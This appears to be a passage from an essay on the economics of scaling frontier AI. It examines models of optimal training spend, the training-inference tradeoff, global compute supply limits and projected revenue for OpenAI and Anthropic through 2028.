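output = consumption + compute + AI research + other investment

Spending on compute and research increases what *GATE* calls effective compute, which combines the number of chips with the efficiency of hardware and software. One part of the simulation converts effective compute into automated work, and another converts that work into output, which the economy divides again the next year.

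Compute can go to training or to inference, and each is of limited use without the other. Training increases the share of tasks that AI can do, while inference determines how much of each task it does. If AI can do 30 of an office's 100 tasks, more inference finishes those 30 sooner, but the staff still have to do the other 70, so the gain from adding inference soon shrinks. A larger training run might raise the number to 40, but that helps only if there are enough chips to do the ten new tasks as well. *GATE* solves for the best division of compute as the economy grows.

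The simulated economy can accelerate because each round of automation makes the next investment more affordable and more attractive. Three things slow it down: building chip factories and data centres faster costs more per unit, hardware efficiency has physical limits, and tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. Users can also switch on uncertainty about how much compute automation will need, which should make investors spend more cautiously until they learn more.

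*GATE*'s weakest assumption for studying the finances of AI companies is that a benevolent planner makes every investment decision, aiming for people to consume as much as possible over time. This planner would build a data centre even if all its benefits went to users and the developer renting it went bankrupt. *GATE* is therefore more useful for estimating how much AI would be worth building than how much OpenAI or its lenders could pay for. It also leaves out shortages of training data.

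### How large a run should a company choose?

Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, replace the planner with a company that wants to maximise profit and has no competitors. It chooses how many parameters its model has (*n*), how many tokens to train it on (*d*) and how many tokens to sell (*t*). Its profit is

*t* × [*ωf*(*q*) − *δt*] − (6*nd* + 2*nt*) / *E*

The part in square brackets is the price of a token, which rises with the model's quality, *q*, and falls as the company sells more. *ω* and *δ* set the strength of those two effects. The rest is the compute bill, calculated by dividing the usual counts of operations for training and inference by *E*, the number of operations per dollar. Raising quality requires *n* and *d* to grow together, and the returns diminish as they do.

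The outcome depends on *f*(*q*), which describes how much more customers will pay for a better model. Hao and Merrill use a family of curves with one adjustable number, *γ*. When *γ* is 0, the curve is logarithmic, and each tenfold improvement in quality adds the same amount to the price. When *γ* is −1, the curve is a straight line, and each tenfold improvement adds ten times as much as the one before.

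They then ask how fast the most profitable level of training spending could grow if chips became 1.37 times as cost-effective and methods three times as efficient each year. It could grow at most 4.11-fold a year for the logarithmic curve and 7.59-fold for the straight line, although their formula seems to give about 8.6. They conclude that the actual growth in training compute, about fivefold a year, is too fast unless *γ* is about −0.77 or lower, meaning that the price customers will pay rises almost in proportion to quality.

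This comparison mixes units. The limits apply to dollars, but the fivefold growth is in computing operations. With chips improving by a factor of 1.37 a year, fivefold growth in operations corresponds to about 3.65-fold growth in dollars, which is below even the logarithmic limit.

However, that limit is very loose. For a market of fixed size and serving costs that are small compared with revenue, solving the profit equation directly gives a training bill that hardly grows with the logarithmic curve and grows by a factor of about 5.5 a year with the straight line. Growth by a factor of 3.65 then requires a *γ* of about −0.8. The two corrections nearly cancel out, so Hao and Merrill's conclusion still holds that spending at this pace is profitable only if customers value each improvement almost as much as the last.

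A growing market would relax this requirement. With the logarithmic curve, doubling the number of similar customers roughly doubles the most profitable amount to spend on training, even if nobody will pay more per token. A shortage of data would tighten the requirement. Hao and Merrill find that a developer that has already used all the useful text it can get should spend less as chips improve, because the same run becomes cheaper and a larger one isn't worth the money.

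The weakest assumption in these formal models is that the developer has a monopoly. A monopolist only has to consider whether a new AI model would earn more than its old one. GPT-5 lost its lead within months, so OpenAI also had to consider what it would lose by not training a new one. Competition can lead several companies to do larger training runs than a monopolist would choose, while also lowering the prices they charge to fund those runs.

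#### What customers value in a better model

Whether the price curve flattens depends on what customers want. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a leading developer that increases its training budget exponentially with a follower whose budget stays fixed. Both benefit from better chips and methods. The follower eventually catches up on any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, because the leader has almost no room left to improve. The leader may stay ahead forever if the measure has no maximum.

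The paper illustrates this with two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. Once a cheap model is nearly always right, this engineer has little reason to pay for a better one. The other wants to hand over longer and longer jobs, so a larger model keeps its value.

The same improvement can look small or large depending on the measure. Raising a model's accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent adds less than one percentage point but cuts its mistakes to a tenth. A student might not notice, but a bank that processes a million payments would have 1,000 errors to correct instead of 10,000. Fogelson and colleagues expect cheap models to be enough in some fields and leading models to dominate in others. If they are right, no single *γ* describes the whole market, and a developer's income from larger runs depends on how much its customers benefit from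 fewer errors.

### More copies of a better model

Epoch AI gives a reason to expect more from scale than Hao and Merrill expect. A company trains a model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. With twice the chips, it can run twice as many copies and also train a better model that gets more work out of each chip.

Epoch AI derives a formula from two assumptions. Doubling the inference compute, *I*, doubles the amount of work done. Training compute, *T*, can also replace inference compute: a model trained with *x* times as much compute does the same work with *x*^*c* times less inference. Together these imply that

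output is proportional to *I* × *T*^*c*

and Epoch AI's earlier research puts *c* near 1, with considerable uncertainty. Take a company that uses 10²⁶ operations for training and another 10²⁶ for inference. If it doubles both, output quadruples when *c* is 1 and rises 2.8-fold when *c* is a half.

In a hypothetical economy where AI makes its own chips and reinvests everything it produces, growth would get faster with every doubling. A real developer has to sell the output first. If *c* is 1, doubling its compute bill quadruples its output, and selling four times as much usually means lowering the price. Its revenue doubles only if customers buy four times as much at no less than half the old price.

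Limited evidence suggests that this can be hard. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites figures from Vercel, whose platform connects software developers to AI models. The number of OpenAI tokens passing through the platform nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but their value at published prices rose by only about 15 per cent. If two such doublings quadrupled token sales, revenue would grow by about a third while the compute bill doubled. The figures cover one month on one platform, and OpenAI cut prices sharply in July, so the longer trend may be better.

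Epoch AI says the trade between training and inference typically works over only a few orders of magnitude, and that every product needs some minimum computation however well the model is trained. It therefore expects increasing returns to last for a number of doublings rather than forever.

### The ceiling on total investment

Developers can't use more chips than the world produces, however profitable larger runs become. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's total only tripled in 2025. OpenAI could grow faster than the total because it started with a small share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

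If their share starts at 20 per cent and their compute quadruples every year while the total triples, their share grows by a third each year. It doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI also want more compute, which brings the limit closer. If the five largest developers together held 45 per cent and all grew at this pace, they would need the entire supply in less than three years.

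After that, frontier developers can grow only as fast as the total does. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require worldwide capital expenditure on AI to more than double every year, even after allowing for better chips. That spending is already near $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. If it were $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

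Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, gives a more detailed forecast in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*. The table uses the midpoints of his ranges for the power capacity of new AI data centres and the share that OpenAI and Anthropic take. He gives no share for 2029, so the last row assumes that the two companies take all the new capacity. Together they began 2026 with a little under 4 gigawatts.

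| Year | New capacity worldwide (gigawatts) | Share going to the two companies | Their total at year-end (gigawatts) | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30% | 13 | 3.3 times |
| 2027 | 50 | 45% | 36 | 2.7 times |
| 2028 | 70 | 75% | 88 | 2.5 times |
| 2029 | 95 | 100% | 183 | 2.1 times |

Newer chips do more computation with the same power. When OpenAI tripled its power capacity, its compute grew about fourfold. If that ratio holds, the two companies' compute grows 3.6-fold in 2027, 3.3-fold in 2028 and 2.8-fold in 2029. On these figures, annual growth falls below fourfold in 2027, years before the two companies run out of compute to buy from others. Taking a larger share of the total compute slows the decline in growth but doesn't prevent it.

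Dylan Patel doubts that the two companies can get as much as 75 per cent of the compute at today's prices. Compute typically costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, and almost anyone can earn more than that by running a free model. He thinks the two companies would have to pay $25 million to $50 million to outbid other buyers. Each dollar of their revenue would then buy less compute, which would weaken the loop at a point where Cunningham and colleagues assume it stays strong.

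High prices should encourage more production, but slowly. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, estimated that spending about $6 billion on a chip factory supports a gigawatt of new chips every year, and that a gigawatt can bring in $100 billion in revenue a year. Dylan Patel agreed that such profits would eventually expand supply, but said the signal takes a long time to reach the far end of the supply chain, where the optics company Carl Zeiss makes mirrors for the machines that print advanced chips. He said an offer of $10 billion to expand production would change things at Carl Zeiss, but somebody would have to do the same for every company in the chain. He did not expect that to happen before 2029, because capital is too scarce.

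Even at the ceiling, developers would keep adding chips and finding better methods, so progress would slow rather than stop.

### Can revenue grow fast enough?

One view is that revenue will be limited by what customers want and what developers can charge for. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* (Heninger, 2025) found that OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.2-fold a year, a rate that would have taken it to $1.4 trillion in 2029. OpenAI was forecasting $100 billion to $125 billion for that year, or growth of about 1.5-fold a year. The paper also found that, if fundraising trends continued, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would need more than 60 per cent of all US venture capital by July 2027 and more than the world's entire wealth by 2033.

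The limit on venture capital turned out to matter less than it seemed. On Heninger's trend, Anthropic would have raised a total of about $270 billion by July 2027. It had already raised almost $250 billion by November 2026, much of it from the stock market and its suppliers. Larger sources of capital can postpone the limit, but companies eventually have to pay for larger training runs from revenue.

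Those who expect bounded demand also argue that most of AI's value goes to people other than its developers. Dylan Patel, who is optimistic about revenue, agrees that customers have so far kept most of the value. The trading firm Jane Street, for example, makes far more from the tokens it buys than Anthropic makes from selling them. Competition lets customers keep that gain. The gain is also still hard to detect in most businesses. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

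Peterson starts from investors' valuations rather than customer demand. To justify their spring 2026 valuations, OpenAI and Anthropic would need combined annual revenue in ten years of $733 billion under generous assumptions, or $2.79 trillion under stricter ones. If the world were then spending $5 trillion a year on AI software and services, they would need 15 to 56 per cent of it. Their valuations have risen since. Peterson thinks subscriptions and metered access could bring in enough revenue if demanding conditions were met, but that investors may also be counting on other income, such as a share of the profits from new drugs.

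The opposing view is that AI companies will sell labour rather than software, and the market for labour is much larger. Dwarkesh Patel suggests that a gigawatt might one day run the equivalent of a million office workers. At $100,000 a year each, they would bring in $100 billion, compared with a compute cost of $10 billion to $15 billion. The weak point in this calculation is the wage because, as Dylan Patel replied, a million new software engineers would lower what a software engineer can charge.

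Cheaper AI could also create demand that surveys of present customers miss. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the economics of advanced AI, gave solar panels as a precedent when speaking to Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. Solar panels were first sold for satellites, a tiny market. As they got cheaper, they spread to remote places, then to sunny countries with subsidies, and finally to the electricity grid, and each new market paid for more investment. Because each market already had a use for electricity, solar is a safer precedent for falling prices than for rising revenue.

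The two views lead to very different forecasts for the next two years. The latest reported annualised revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic total about $130 billion.

| Combined annualised revenue | Late 2026 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing 1.5-fold a year | $130 billion | $195 billion | $290 billion |
| Tripling every year | $130 billion | $390 billion | $1.2 trillion |

The companies' plans are closer to the slower path. Peterson cites a report that Anthropic forecasts revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028. He calculates that OpenAI's revenue would reach about $100 billion a year by the end of 2028 if its planned data centres open on time and it earns as much per gigawatt as it did in 2025.

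Dylan Patel expects the two companies to earn hundreds of billions of dollars in 2027, which is roughly what either path could produce. He is more optimistic about prices, and thinks company-wide revenue could reach $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of that year. On 36 gigawatts that would be more than $2.5 trillion a year, far above even the tripling path, so the figure makes sense only for the capacity that serves customers. He also warns that limits on releasing the best models would reduce revenue.

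He puts total spending on chips, data centres and power at $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2028. The two companies' revenue would equal less than a tenth of that on the slower path and about a third on the faster one. Other AI businesses would contribute too, but lenders and the large cloud companies would have to provide most of the money in either case.

Two years may also be too short to decide between the two views. Shulman points out that partial automation can be worth very little. A self-driving car with ten times the accident rate of a human driver saves the driver's wages but costs more than that to insure. If office work is similar, revenue could stay on the slower path until models are reliable enough to work alone, and then rise quickly. A developer with contracts due in 2027 and 2028 would have to stay solvent until then.
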